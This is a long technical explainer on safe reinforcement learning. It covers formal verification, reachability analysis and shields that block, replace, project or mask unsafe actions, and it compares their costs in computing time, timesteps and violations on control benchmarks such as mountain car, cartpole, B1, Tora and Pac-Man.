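# Safe reinforcement learning by verification during training, and its cost in time and timesteps

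## Reinforcement learning, safety properties and the costs of checking them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each timestep the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The agent's policy, the rule that maps states to actions, is now usually a neural network. Training means running many episodes, each a single attempt from a starting state to an end, and adjusting the network so that later episodes earn more reward.

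An untrained agent does not know which actions are dangerous, and by default it finds out by taking them. One response is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the requirement covers, whereas a test checks only some of those cases. Researchers have used verification during training in two ways. Some place a shield between the agent and the environment to check each proposed action and block or replace any it cannot show to be safe. Others use verification-in-the-loop training, which alternates training with formal checks of the policy and stops only when a proof succeeds. Both approaches need computing time for the proofs, and they can change how much experience the agent needs and how often it acts dangerously while learning.

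### The learning problem

The usual mathematical model for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, define it as a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition dynamics T, a reward function r and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. T gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the present state and action (the "Markov" property). The agent seeks a policy that maximizes the expected value of r0 + γr1 + γ²r2 + …. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 timesteps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The sum accounts for safety only if the designer includes it in the reward.

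Three learning algorithms recur in this field. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a network to estimate the long-run reward of each available action and picks the action with the highest estimate, so it suits tasks with a short list of actions. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) trains one network to output a continuous action, such as a torque, and a second network to score that action. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) improves the policy while discouraging any single update from changing it much.

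Constrained methods such as CPO (constrained policy optimisation) penalise or limit risk during learning, without proving that the resulting policy respects the limit. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) classes them as soft constraints, because the agent can still try any action and is often unsafe early in training. It distinguishes them from methods with probabilistic guarantees, which may occasionally allow an unsafe action, and from methods with hard guarantees. A large practical advantage of soft constraints is that they need no explicit model of the environment, since the agent learns about danger from experience. They may be a good choice where mistakes do little damage.

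### What a verifier checks

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, while a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as reaching a goal. Verifiers commonly take a property as a pair of conditions, P and Q, and check whether the policy's output satisfies Q for every state that satisfies P.

Properties also differ in how many steps they cover. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must not choose "forward" when an obstacle is directly in front of it. This is a step-wise property, which a verifier can check by analysing the network alone, without a model of the robot's environment. "The robot never collides, from any of these starting positions" is a multi-step property. To prove it, the verifier must analyse the network and the environment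 together, because each one's output affects the other's next input. A policy that behaves acceptably at every step may still reach an unsafe state as small errors compound. Reaching a goal is normally a multi-step property too, and in practice tools often prove that the agent reaches it within a fixed number of steps.

Reachability analysis is the main technique for multi-step properties. It is easiest to follow on a system with two variables, and one of the standard benchmarks, B1, will serve:

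x1' = x2

x2' = u·x2² − x1

The prime means "rate of change", and u is the action, which the policy updates every 0.2 time units. In *ReachNN*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019) start this system anywhere in a small box, with x1 between 0.8 and 0.9 and x2 between 0.5 and 0.6. The box holds infinitely many starting points, so simulations can't cover them all. Reachability analysis instead moves the whole box forward. The verifier first computes a set containing every u that the network could output for states in the box. It then computes a set containing every state the system could reach in 0.2 time units under any of those u values, and repeats both calculations from that set. If none of the sets of states touches an unsafe region, the policy is safe for the number of steps computed, which is called the horizon of the proof. If one of them lies entirely inside the goal region, the policy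 reaches the goal from every starting point in the box.

Verifiers can rarely compute these sets exactly, and Huang and colleagues note that the general problem is undecidable. Verifiers instead compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the true one and some extra states. Proofs remain valid because if the larger set contains no unsafe states, neither does the true set. However, an unsafe state among the extra ones can cause a false alarm.

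B1 with the control switched off shows how bad the false alarms can get. With u = 0 the state circles the origin, and a square of starting states turns with it without changing size. Suppose the verifier can only store upright boxes. After 0.2 time units the square is slightly tilted, and the upright box around it has sides longer by a factor of cos 0.2 + sin 0.2, about 1.18. The next step starts from this larger box and enlarges it again. After 25 steps a box 0.1 wide has grown to about 6.1 wide, while the true set is still a square with sides of 0.1. A box that size overlaps almost any unsafe region near the origin, so the proof fails even when the system is safe.

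Huang and colleagues had a similar problem with a neural network controller. A method based on plain intervals produced boxes that grew uncontrollably and exceeded the tolerance at 25 steps. ReachNN, which approximates the network with polynomials and so tracks how the variables depend on one another, proved that the same network reaches its goal after 35 steps. But ReachNN did worse than Verisig, an existing tool, on a controller with sigmoid activations for Tora, a benchmark with four variables. ReachNN ran for 32,499 seconds (nine hours) without producing a proof, while Verisig proved the property in 34 seconds.

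Those figures are from 2019. Verifiers have since become much faster, but their results still differ. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) ran six tools on a Tora controller that has to keep all four variables between −2 and 2 for 20 steps. Their own tool, CLIPPER, took 0.7 seconds, while OVERTVerify took 984 seconds. CROWN-Reach was inconclusive, which they note does not imply that the system is unsafe.

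To confirm that a policy is unsafe, one replays the counterexample by starting the model in the suspect state and running the policy to see whether it breaks the property. A counterexample from an over-approximation may fail this test because it may lie among the extra states that the over-approximation includes. The common remedy is to split the starting region into smaller pieces and analyse each one, which gives tighter bounds, but Marzari and colleagues point out that the number of pieces grows exponentially in the worst case. In verification-in-the-loop training, a false alarm therefore takes extra time, either for more splitting or for another round of training that the policy did not need.

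A reachability proof also stops at its horizon. An inductive invariant does not. It is a set of safe states that contains all the starting states and that the system cannot leave, so it covers every future step at once. B1 with u = 0 has an easy one. The far corner of the starting box, at (0.9, 0.6), is about 1.08 from the origin, so a disc of radius 1.1 contains every start. The squared distance from the origin, x1² + x2², changes at the rate

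2·x1·x2 + 2·x2·(u·x2² − x1) = 2·u·x2³

which is zero when u is zero. No trajectory leaves the disc. If safety means keeping x1 between −1.2 and 1.2, the whole disc is safe and the proof is finished, with no step-by-step computation and no growing boxes. The same formula covers many other policies. If a policy updates u continuously and never gives it the same sign as x2, the distance cannot grow, and a condition on single outputs of the network has become a guarantee for all time.

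Finding such a set is harder for more complex systems. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) computes invariants for simple programs rather than for the neural network itself, then uses those programs to shield the network. Even so, the paper reports that it is difficult and perhaps impossible to find a single safe linear program for an inverted pendulum.

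### Three guarantees that papers often run together

In papers on reinforcement learning, "safe" or "verified" may mean that every action during training is safe, that every intermediate policy is safe, or only that the final policy has been proved safe. A method can provide one of these guarantees without the others.

A shield keeps an agent's actions safe during training by allowing only the proposed actions it can prove safe. Krasowski and colleagues reserve the term "provably safe reinforcement learning" for methods with hard guarantees in both training and operation, and their survey excludes methods that only verify a learned policy. However, the guarantee applies to the network and the shield together. The network may still propose dangerous actions at the end of training, so removing the shield then leaves no proof of safety. Because of over-approximation, the shield can prove only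 some of the safe actions safe. It will sometimes block a harmless action, and the agent never learns whether that action would have increased its reward.

Proving every intermediate policy safe is a stronger claim about the policies themselves, because each version that training produces has its own proof. These proofs do not automatically cover every action, since agents explore while they learn. DQN takes some actions at random, and DDPG commonly adds noise to the network's output. These actions may be unsafe even when the policy's own choices are proven safe, unless the verifier included them or something else filters them.

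A proof of the final policy alone does not cover the training period. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024), for example, describes a method that trains a controller together with a certificate, a second function whose properties would establish that the controller behaves correctly. A verifier then searches for states that break the certificate's conditions. When it finds one, the method adds points near that state to the training data and trains again, until the verifier finds no more. The last controller has a full proof, but every earlier one failed the check, and nothing in the loop stops those controllers from acting badly. This hardly matters in a simulator, but when a robot learns on a factory floor, the most dangerous period is over before the proof exists.

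All three guarantees depend on a model of the environment. Krasowski and colleagues require the model to be conformant, meaning that it covers everything safety-relevant that the real system might do, including noise and whatever the designers are unsure of. The model can be much simpler than reality as long as it errs on the side of including too much. Without such a model, they say, provably safe methods do not apply. For example, a proof that assumes a frictionless track does not cover a cart on a rusty one. Marzari and colleagues still list this need for a model among the open problems of 2026, since most verification methods assume dynamics that are known or closely approximated. Even a step-wise property, which a verifier can check on the network alone, relies on a judgement about the environment, because someone first had to decide that the forbidden action was dangerous in those states.

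### Training time, timesteps and violations

Training time is the elapsed computing time in seconds, including verification. It depends on the computer and, as the difference between nine hours and 34 seconds on Tora suggests, very heavily on the verifier. Training times from papers that used different hardware are only loosely comparable.

Timesteps count the agent's interactions with its environment. A faster computer does not change their number, and a proof uses none because the verifier works on a model. A method can therefore spend time on verification to save timesteps, and whether this is worthwhile depends on how long each timestep takes and how much it costs. Timesteps in a simulator are quick and cost very little. If one takes a millisecond, saving 50,000 of them saves 50 seconds, so a method that spends ten minutes on proofs to do so is slower overall. A physical machine runs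 at its own speed. At one action every 0.2 seconds, 100,000 timesteps take 20,000 seconds, or more than five and a half hours, not counting the time to reset the machine after each episode, the wear on its parts and the operator's wages. Yang and colleagues make this argument for their own method, which is slower than ordinary training when measured in seconds but which they expect to be worthwhile where actions are costly. But a shield that checks each action as it arises must finish before the action is due, so on a real machine its computing time also limits how fast the machine can react.

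A violation occurs when the agent breaks the stated property. Violations counted during training measure the harm done while learning, while those counted afterwards measure the safety of the finished policy. Zero violations in 100 test episodes is evidence that the policy is safe, but not proof. Totals also depend on how long the agent trains and which states it visits. An agent that trains for ten times as many timesteps has ten times as many chances to go wrong, and an agent may have no violations only because it never reached the states the property covers. Comparison with an unverified baseline, which uses the same learning algorithm without a shield or verifier, helps to tell these cases apart.

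### The six benchmarks

Yang and colleagues recorded all three costs on six small control tasks taken from Trainify, a verification-in-the-loop method from 2022. They used DQN for mountain car and cartpole, where the agent chooses from a short list of actions, and DDPG for the other four. The tasks are fairly standard, but the properties defined for them vary from paper to paper.

| Benchmark | State variables | Action | Task |
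|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | position, velocity | accelerate left, coast, accelerate right | reach the top of the right-hand hill |
| Cartpole | cart position and velocity, pole angle and angular velocity | push left or right | keep the pole upright |
| Pendulum | angle, angular velocity | torque | swing up to vertical |
| B1 | x1, x2 | u | reach a target box |
| B2 | x1, x2 | u | reach a target box |
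| Tora | cart position and velocity, arm angle and angular velocity | u, which turns the arm | bring everything to rest at zero |

In mountain car the car starts near the bottom of a valley, at rest, with a position between −0.6 and −0.4. The goal is at 0.5. Gymnasium's *Mountain Car*, the documentation page from a widely used collection of test environments, gives the dynamics as

velocity(t+1) = velocity(t) + 0.001 × (action − 1) − 0.0025 × cos(3 × position(t))

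position(t+1) = position(t) + velocity(t+1)

where the action is 0, 1 or 2 for left, coast and right. The environment keeps the position between −1.2 and 0.6 and the velocity between −0.07 and 0.07, and sets the velocity to zero when the car hits a wall. The constants explain why the task is interesting. At position 0 the slope pulls the car back with 0.0025, and the engine can supply only 0.001, so the car cannot drive straight up. It has to back up the left-hand slope and use the momentum. The reward is −1 per timestep and an episode stops after 200, which means that every failed attempt scores exactly −200 and the agent gets no hint of improvement until it first succeeds.

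In cartpole, by contrast, the agent earns 1 for each timestep it survives. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* starts all four variables between −0.05 and 0.05 and ends the episode when the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. The maximum score is 500 in the newer version and 200 in the older one. *Cart Pole* in Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, lists observation ranges twice as wide, up to 4.8 units and 24 degrees, but episodes end before the agent reaches those limits.

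The pendulum hangs from a fixed point and starts at a random angle. In Gymnasium, the agent applies a torque between −2 and 2 and observes the cosine and sine of the angle and the angular velocity, which ranges from −8 to 8. The angle and angular velocity alone are enough to describe the state. The reward at each timestep is −(θ² + 0.1·θ'² + 0.001·torque²), where θ is the angle from upright and θ' is the angular velocity. It ranges from about −16.3 at worst to 0 at best. Other papers use "pendulum" for a different task, in which the rod starts near the top and the controller only has to keep it there.

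The variables in B1 and B2 have no physical meaning. B1 is the system described above whose states circle, and its target has x1 between 0 and 0.2 and x2 between 0.05 and 0.3. B2 follows x1' = x2 − x1³ and x2' = u. In the version Huang and colleagues verified, both variables start between 0.7 and 0.9, and the target has x1 between −0.3 and 0.1 and x2 between −0.35 and 0.5.

Tora stands for "translational oscillations by a rotational actuator". A spring ties a cart to a wall, and an arm inside the cart can rotate; the controller turns the arm to calm the cart. *Learning Approximate Forward Reachable Sets Using Separating Kernels* (2020) traces the model to a 1996 paper by Jankovic and colleagues and gives its equations as

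x1' = x2

x2' = −x1 + 0.1·sin x3

x3' = x4

x4' = u

The cart's position and velocity are x1 and x2, and the arm's angle and angular velocity are x3 and x4. The term −x1 is the spring's force. The arm influences the cart only through 0.1·sin x3, which never exceeds 0.1 in magnitude, so the controller can apply little force to the cart.

Yang and colleagues print the right-hand sides of B1, B2 and Tora as rules for the next state, so that the new x1, for example, equals the old x2. This is probably a notation error, since the right-hand sides of the standard equations are derivatives. Read literally, the printed rules describe a different system. For a Tora cart at −0.76 with velocity −0.44 and the arm at 0.525, they give a position of −0.44 and a velocity of 0.81 one timestep later. An Euler step properly converts derivatives into a next-state rule by adding to each variable its rate of change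 multiplied by the length of the step. With a step of 0.5, the cart moves to −0.98 and its velocity becomes −0.035.

Even a correct Euler step changes the system somewhat. Without the arm, the real cart would swing on its spring forever with the same amplitude, but each Euler step of 0.5 multiplies the amplitude by about 1.12, so ten steps roughly triple it. Verisig's 34-second proof in 2019 was for the continuous equations. Akinwande and colleagues kept the same starting and goal boxes but used Euler steps of 0.5, and found that a sigmoid controller of the same size does not meet the requirement to reach the goal.

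## Shields computed from a model before training begins

A shield that checks only the next timestep can act too late. A car heading for a cliff breaks no safety property until it goes over, so the shield has to intervene while braking can still stop the car. Before training begins, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) finds every point where the shield must intervene. It turns the safety property and a simplified model of the environment into a game, solves the game once and stores the solution. During training, the shield only looks up which actions the solution allows. Solving the game therefore adds a fixed amount of time, however many timesteps the agent takes.

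### A safety game small enough to solve by hand

Constructing the shield starts with two automata, which are machines with a finite number of states. Each changes state according to the agent's action and an observation of the environment. The first automaton encodes the safety property. Its states can record the past, so it can express rules such as "once open, the valve stays open for three seconds" as well as "never enter this region". The second, called the abstraction, encodes everything the environment might do in response to each action. It doesn't need to include probabilities, but it must be conformant in Krasowski and colleagues' sense.

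Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a hot-water tank. A smaller tank is easy to solve by hand. Suppose its level must stay above 0 litres and below 8. The agent sets the valve once a second, and after each switch the valve must keep its new position for two seconds. The level rises by 0, 1 or 2 litres each second while the valve is open, and stays the same or falls by 1 while it is closed. In the game, the agent chooses the valve position, an opponent chooses any change in level that the abstraction allows, and the agent loses if the level reaches 0 or 8. A state consists of a level from 1 to 7, the position of the valve, and whether the valve is locked because it switched a second ago, so there are 28 states.

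To solve the game, one works backwards from the losses. If the valve is locked open at 6 or 7 litres, the level can rise by 2 and the agent can't prevent it. If the valve is locked closed at 1 litre, the tank can run dry. These three states are lost, so the shield has to forbid actions that can lead to them. It forbids opening the valve at 4 litres or more. Opening at 4 can't take the level past 6 in the next second, but it can leave the valve locked open at 6. The shield also forbids closing at 2 litres, because a second later the valve could be locked closed at 1. Every unlocked state still has at least one permitted action, and the other locked states lead only to unlocked ones, so the calculation stops here.

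| Valve position (unlocked) | 1 litre | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | must open | either | either | must stay closed | must stay closed | must stay closed | must stay closed |
| Open | must stay open | must stay open | either | either | either | must close | must close |

The 25 remaining states form the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can stay safe forever whatever the opponent does. It works as an inductive invariant for any policy that keeps to the table, so the guarantee has no horizon. In general, if W is the winning region and δ(g, l, a) is the state that follows game state g after observation l and action a, the shield allows

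{ a : δ(g, l, a) is in W }

Some games have no winning region, so no shield exists for them. Suppose the small tank overflowed at 5 litres instead of 8. At 1 litre with the valve closed, the tank could run dry if the agent kept the valve closed, or overflow two seconds later if the agent opened it. That state is therefore losing, and so is any state from which the agent cannot be sure of avoiding a losing state. In this game that includes every state, which the designer finds out before training starts.

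The full-sized example has a 100-litre tank and a three-second rule, which give a game of 602 states. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, since three seconds at 2 litres a second could add 6 litres. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction could then cause a violation. If the real tank doesn't fit the abstraction, for example because it fills at 3 litres a second, the game counts as a win for the agent and the shield no longer guarantees safety.

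### Offering safe actions or overwriting unsafe ones

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, and the agent picks one of them. A post-posed shield checks the action after the agent has chosen and substitutes a safe one only if the choice is unsafe. Both keep the agent in the winning region, but they affect learning differently.

Preemptive shielding requires a learning algorithm that can handle a changing list of actions. Post-posed shielding works with any algorithm, and even with a policy that has finished training, but it is unclear what the agent should learn about a proposed action that the shield replaces. If the agent proposes opening a valve and the shield keeps it closed, the reward that follows comes from keeping it closed. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent can either record a penalty for the action it proposed or assign that action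 the reward it received. With the second option, the agent may well come to propose unsafe actions routinely, which does no harm as long as the shield keeps correcting them. In both cases, the shield has to stay in place after training.

They also let the agent submit a ranked list of several actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. Continuous actions such as torques need other kinds of replacement, since a shield cannot list them one by one. With either type of shield, a learning algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes still converges, provided that the agent can observe both the shield's state and the environment's. In the tank example, the agent must know how full the tank is and whether the valve is locked.

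### The 2017 experiments

In the water tank experiment, the agent had to save energy without knowing how the heater's consumption depended on the water level. Building the shield took less than a second. Alshiekh and colleagues used Q-learning and SARSA, two algorithms that can store their value estimates in a table. Both found an optimal policy with or without the shield, but significantly sooner with it.

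The other experiments gave mostly similar results. In two grid worlds, where a robot had to avoid walls and either bombs or a moving opponent, the shields took 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds to build, and only the unshielded agents received negative rewards. A simulated car trained with DQN never crashed with a shield, but without one it was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield prevented the submarine from running out of oxygen or surfacing too early, but it did not make the agent's score improve any faster.

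The paper plots reward per episode but does not count violations, so it does not show how many the shields prevented. The shielded agents in the grid worlds may have learned faster partly because they updated their estimates for at least two actions at once whenever the shield corrected an action, and for up to four when they submitted a ranking of three. In the larger grid, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the optimal path. The other shielded agents were safe but took a longer route.

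### Allowing a small risk

A classical shield blocks every action that could lead to a violation, however improbable. On a slippery floor this may leave almost nothing to do, and sometimes every action carries some risk. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore use an abstraction with probabilities. For each action a they compute p(a), the probability of a violation if the agent takes a and then makes the safest possible choices. If p* is the lowest such probability in the current state, their shield allows a when

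δ · p(a) ≤ p*

At δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, at δ = 0.5 it allows actions with up to twice the lowest available risk, and at δ = 0 it allows every action.

The shields were tested on Pac-Man, where a violation means that a ghost catches the player. Each shield looked ten steps ahead, and the results cover 300 training episodes.

| Maze size and ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
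|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7, one ghost | 584 s | 4% | 84% |
| 17×6, two ghosts | 1,072 s | 4% | 40% |
| 17×10, three ghosts | 3,681 s | 1% | 7% |
| 27×25, four ghosts | 19,941 s | 0% | 0% |

The benefit shrinks as the number of ghosts grows because several ghosts can surround the player, and a ten-step horizon is too short to predict this. Even in the largest maze, the shield raised the average score from −129 to 340, but computing the shield took five and a half hours on a single processor core. The computation was possible only because the shield ignores the dots that Pac-Man collects, which affect the score but not safety. In one maze, leaving out the dots reduced the model from about 10^50 states to 10^12.

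Current tools are much easier to use. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a library that computes shields and attaches them to Gymnasium environments, and MiniGridSafe, a set of small grid worlds with automatically generated models. These shields treat an action as safe if its risk is at most an absolute threshold, so here a lower threshold is stricter. If no action qualifies, the shield allows the least risky one.

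The experiments compared PPO agents trained with and without preemptive shields, with five training runs per setting. In the first task, the agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of sliding north or south, depending on the tile. Shielded agents with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 earned high rewards early and had few violations. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In the second task, the agent must avoid a patrolling adversary, and the shield had a threshold of zero. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, whereas the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary and its violations rose steadily. These conditions favour a shield, because the software generates each model from the environment and the two match exactly. The tool must list every state of the model, which limits it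 to small state spaces.

A stricter threshold makes the agent safer but limits its exploration. Both thresholds worked well beside the lava, but the choice affected reward in a version of the game Snake used by Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. They compute risks during play for the next crossing only, instead of for every state in advance. Looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second even in the worst case. In training, the snake earned slightly less reward with a threshold of 0.01 than with one of 0.5, because the shield kept it away from apples whenever there was a slight chance of a collision, and the opponent ate its own apples first. Jansen and colleagues suggest loosening the shield when the agent stops making progress and tightening it when progress resumes.

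### What a risk threshold guarantees

With a threshold of 1%, the agent's overall probability of breaking the property can still exceed 1%, because the shield evaluates each action as if the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards, but then lets it take another risk at the next timestep. An agent that takes a new 1% risk of breaking the property at each of 100 timesteps has a 63% chance of breaking it overall.

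Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, give an example in which the agent chooses twice between a safe action and a gamble with a 10% chance of disaster, then faces a further 10% chance that it cannot avoid. Its total risk is 10% if it plays safe twice, 19% if it gambles once and 27.1% if it gambles twice. If the limit is 20%, the shield should allow the second gamble only if the agent did not take the first, but a shield that uses only the current state cannot make this distinction. Pranger and Könighofer's rule with a threshold of 0.2 allows both gambles, because each has a risk of 19% when the agent reaches it. They describe their shields as provably enforcing the threshold, which is true of each decision but not of the episode as a whole. The problem disappears at a threshold of zero, because risks of zero add up to zero. Their adversary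 experiment therefore has a hard guarantee, unlike their lava experiment.

Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield, even one that remembers the past, can both keep every policy within the limit and leave every safe policy alone. Suppose the limit is 50% and a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a safe exit and a fatal one. A policy that would take the fatal exit in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but a policy that would take it in both always dies. The shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the room the agent didn't enter. If it allows the fatal exit in both rooms, it permits the policy that always dies, and if it blocks the exit in either room, it interferes with a policy that was safe.

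In practice, Heck and colleagues start with a classical shield and add choices from the agent's logs, keeping each addition only if the worst policy the shield now permits stays within the limit. In a power-management task with a limit of 5%, an agent trained only for reward had a 47.9% chance of reaching a bad state. The usual kind of threshold shield blocked nothing, so this chance stayed the same. The classical shield cut it to zero and allowed 77.1% of the agent's choices, while the new shield kept it at 5% and allowed 84.8%. On a drone task with a 20% limit, the classical shield allowed 20.7% of choices and the new one allowed 65.6%. The tests used fixed agents, so they don't show whether the extra freedom would help an agent learn.

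*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Le Court et al., 2025) also provides a strict bound on total risk, during and after training, by adding information to the agent's state. Both methods require the designer to know the dynamics that matter for safety, though newer work such as *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns them from data.

### Continuous states and the 41-hour shield

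The games above have finitely many states. In mountain car, B1 or Tora the state varies continuously, so the designer first has to divide the state space into a grid and treat each cell as one state of the game. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) measured how long it takes to compute a shield this way for a bouncing ball, whose state is its height and velocity. Every 0.1 seconds the agent decides whether to hit the ball, which works only when the ball is at least 4 metres up. The ball must never come to rest.

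Finding which cells the ball can reach from each cell under each action takes the most computation. Brorholt and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. One is reachability analysis with the tool JuliaReach, which over-approximates the set of reachable cells and so never misses one. Their own method simulates the ball from evenly spaced points in each cell and records where it lands. This is much quicker, but the game omits any reachable cell that no sample hits, so the shield may allow an unsafe action.

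| Method | Cell width | Computing time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, 4 points per cell | 0.02 | 1 min 50 s | violation found in testing |
| Sampling, 16 points per cell | 0.02 | 2 min 14 s | no violation found |
| Sampling, 16 points per cell | 0.01 | 19 min | no violation found |
| JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 0.01 | 24 h 30 min | could not show that the starting state is safe |
| JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 0.01 | 41 h 5 min | safe by construction |

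The shield that took 41 hours to compute has four times as many cells as the one that took two minutes, so the times are not quite comparable. JuliaReach needed the finer grid because with wider cells it could not prove that a safe strategy exists. On equal grids, sampling was about 130 times faster. The ball is also an easier case for JuliaReach than a nonlinear system would be, because it moves according to linear equations between bounces.

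Brorholt and colleagues tested the sampled shields by running a million episodes with an agent that acted at random, which challenges a shield more than a trained agent would. When no violation occurred, they called the shield statistically safe and stated with 99% confidence that the probability of a safe episode was at least 99.9999%. The usual calculation gives about 99.9995% for a million episodes without a violation, and they report that figure for their other systems. Either figure is strong evidence that the shield is safe with a random agent, but a learning agent may seek out states that random actions seldom reach.

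Sampling gave a misleading result for one of those other systems, a voltage converter. On a coarse grid with two sample points per variable, the method produced a shield that passed the test. With three or four points per variable, it found transitions that the sparser samples had missed, and it produced no shield because it could not guarantee safety from the starting state. The first shield may well be safe in practice, since a coarse grid makes the game harder than reality, but it was not backed by a sound proof.

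The number of cells also grows rapidly with the number of variables. With 100 intervals per variable, B1 needs 10,000 cells and Tora needs 100 million. A better choice of variables can greatly reduce the number. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) describes a cartpole shield that leaves out the cart, because the property concerns only the pole, and then changes coordinates so that the boundary between safe and unsafe states lines up with the grid. This reduces the number of cells from 900 to 400. For the bouncing ball, *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) replaces height with mechanical energy and builds a shield of 1,300 cells in 5 seconds, whereas the 2023 shield had about 900,000 cells and took two minutes. *Uppaal Coshy* still finds the reachable cells by simulation, so its shield also comes without a proof.

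### When blocking saves timesteps and when it hides experience

A violation often ends the episode, and the agent then spends timesteps getting back to where it was. A shield that blocks the violation saves those timesteps and leaves the agent fewer actions to try. The saving should be greatest when an untrained agent rarely survives long enough to find the reward, as in the smallest Pac-Man maze or with the MiniGridSafe adversary.

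The size of the saving is harder to establish, because many of these experiments measure progress by episode. The shield prevents early defeats, so shielded episodes tend to last longer and give the agent more experience. For this reason, Könighofer and colleagues trained each of their Snake agents for the same number of timesteps, 270,000. The shielded agents still earned more reward during training, but some of that reward came from the shield rather than from learning. In a simpler version of the experiment, the shielded agent scored well from the start.

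Switching the shield off after training separates its effect on what the agent learned from its effect on which actions the agent can take. Könighofer and colleagues tested each trained policy in 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one. Some of the agents had trained with an "informed" shield, which penalizes the agent for each action the shield blocks.

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
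|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, threshold 0.01 | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, threshold 0.01 | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, threshold 0.5 | 741 | 925 |

When tested without a shield, the agent that had trained without one did best. The others had never experienced a collision caused by a blocked action, so they had not learned from collisions to avoid those actions. Penalising blocked actions only partly made up for this. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that this is because the shield penalises an action several moves before the collision it might cause, which makes the connection harder to learn. When tested with the shield, all four agents won about equally often. In this game, shielding prevented violations during training but made little difference to how well the final agent played.

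In other tasks, having the shield on during training makes a large difference. Brorholt and colleagues trained an agent to follow another car as closely as possible without hitting it. Its average cost was 11,371 when they added the shield after training and 6,912, or 39% lower, when the shield was on from the beginning. They explain that an agent trained without a shield may learn a strategy that depends on unsafe actions, which the shield then keeps overriding, while an agent trained with the shield learns the best strategy it can within the shield's limits. Choosing the replacement actions more cleverly recovered only about 5% of the cost, so for this task the shield had to be in place during training.

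## Replacing, projecting and masking unsafe actions, tested on the pendulum and a quadrotor

A shield that forbids opening a valve leaves only the option of keeping it closed, but one that rejects a motor torque may leave a whole range of safe torques. Krasowski and colleagues sort shields by how they handle unsafe actions. Some replace an unsafe action with any safe one, some project it to the nearest safe one, and some mask unsafe actions so that the agent can choose only safe ones. Their benchmark, published in 2022 and revised in 2023, compares all three using the same safety check.

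### One torque, three corrections

The check is a safety function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if the verifier can show that action a is safe in state s, and 0 if it can't. An action is safe if every state it could lead to satisfies the safety property and still offers at least one verified action. The provably safe actions in state s are

A_φ(s) = { a : φ(s, a) = 1 }

An agent stays safe if it starts in a state with a provably safe action and takes only provably safe actions. Over-approximation may leave some safe actions out of the provably safe set.

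The benchmark's pendulum follows θ'' = 9.81·sin θ + a, where θ is the angle from upright in radians and the torque a lies between −30 and 30. Suppose each timestep is an Euler step of 0.05 seconds and the rod must stay within 0.5 radians (29 degrees) of upright. The shield needs a control invariant set, which is a set of safe states in which some action always keeps the system inside the set. A simple one contains every state in which both θ and θ + 0.2·θ' lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The second expression is the angle the rod would reach in 0.2 seconds at its current speed. Staying in this set never requires a torque larger than 20.3, which is below the limit of 30.

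Suppose the rod is leaning at 0.3 radians and falling outwards at 0.5 radians per second, and the agent proposes a torque of 20, which would push it over faster. After one timestep, θ + 0.2·θ' will be 0.454 + 0.01·a. This must not exceed 0.5, so the provably safe torques run from −30 to 4.6.

Replacement executes

a if φ(s, a) = 1, and ψ(s) otherwise

where ψ either draws a random action from A_φ(s) or calls a fail-safe controller that is already known to be safe. In this state the random draws average −12.7.

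Projection executes the action â that solves

minimise dist(a, â) subject to φ(s, â) = 1

which here is 4.6.

Masking is preemptive, whereas the other two corrections are post-posed. If the agent chooses from a list, masking sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and scales up the rest:

π_m(a|s) = φ(s, a)·π(a|s) / (sum of π(a'|s) over all a' in A_φ(s))

For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues squeeze the whole action range A into the safe range:

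ã = (a − min A) · (max A_φ − min A_φ) / (max A − min A) + min A_φ

Their version requires both ranges to have the same centre, so the safe range must shrink to between −4.6 and 4.6. This rules out hard braking, and the proposed action of 20 becomes 3.1.

| Correction | Torque executed | Safe torques at the next timestep |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement (average draw) | −12.7 | −30 to 14.1 |
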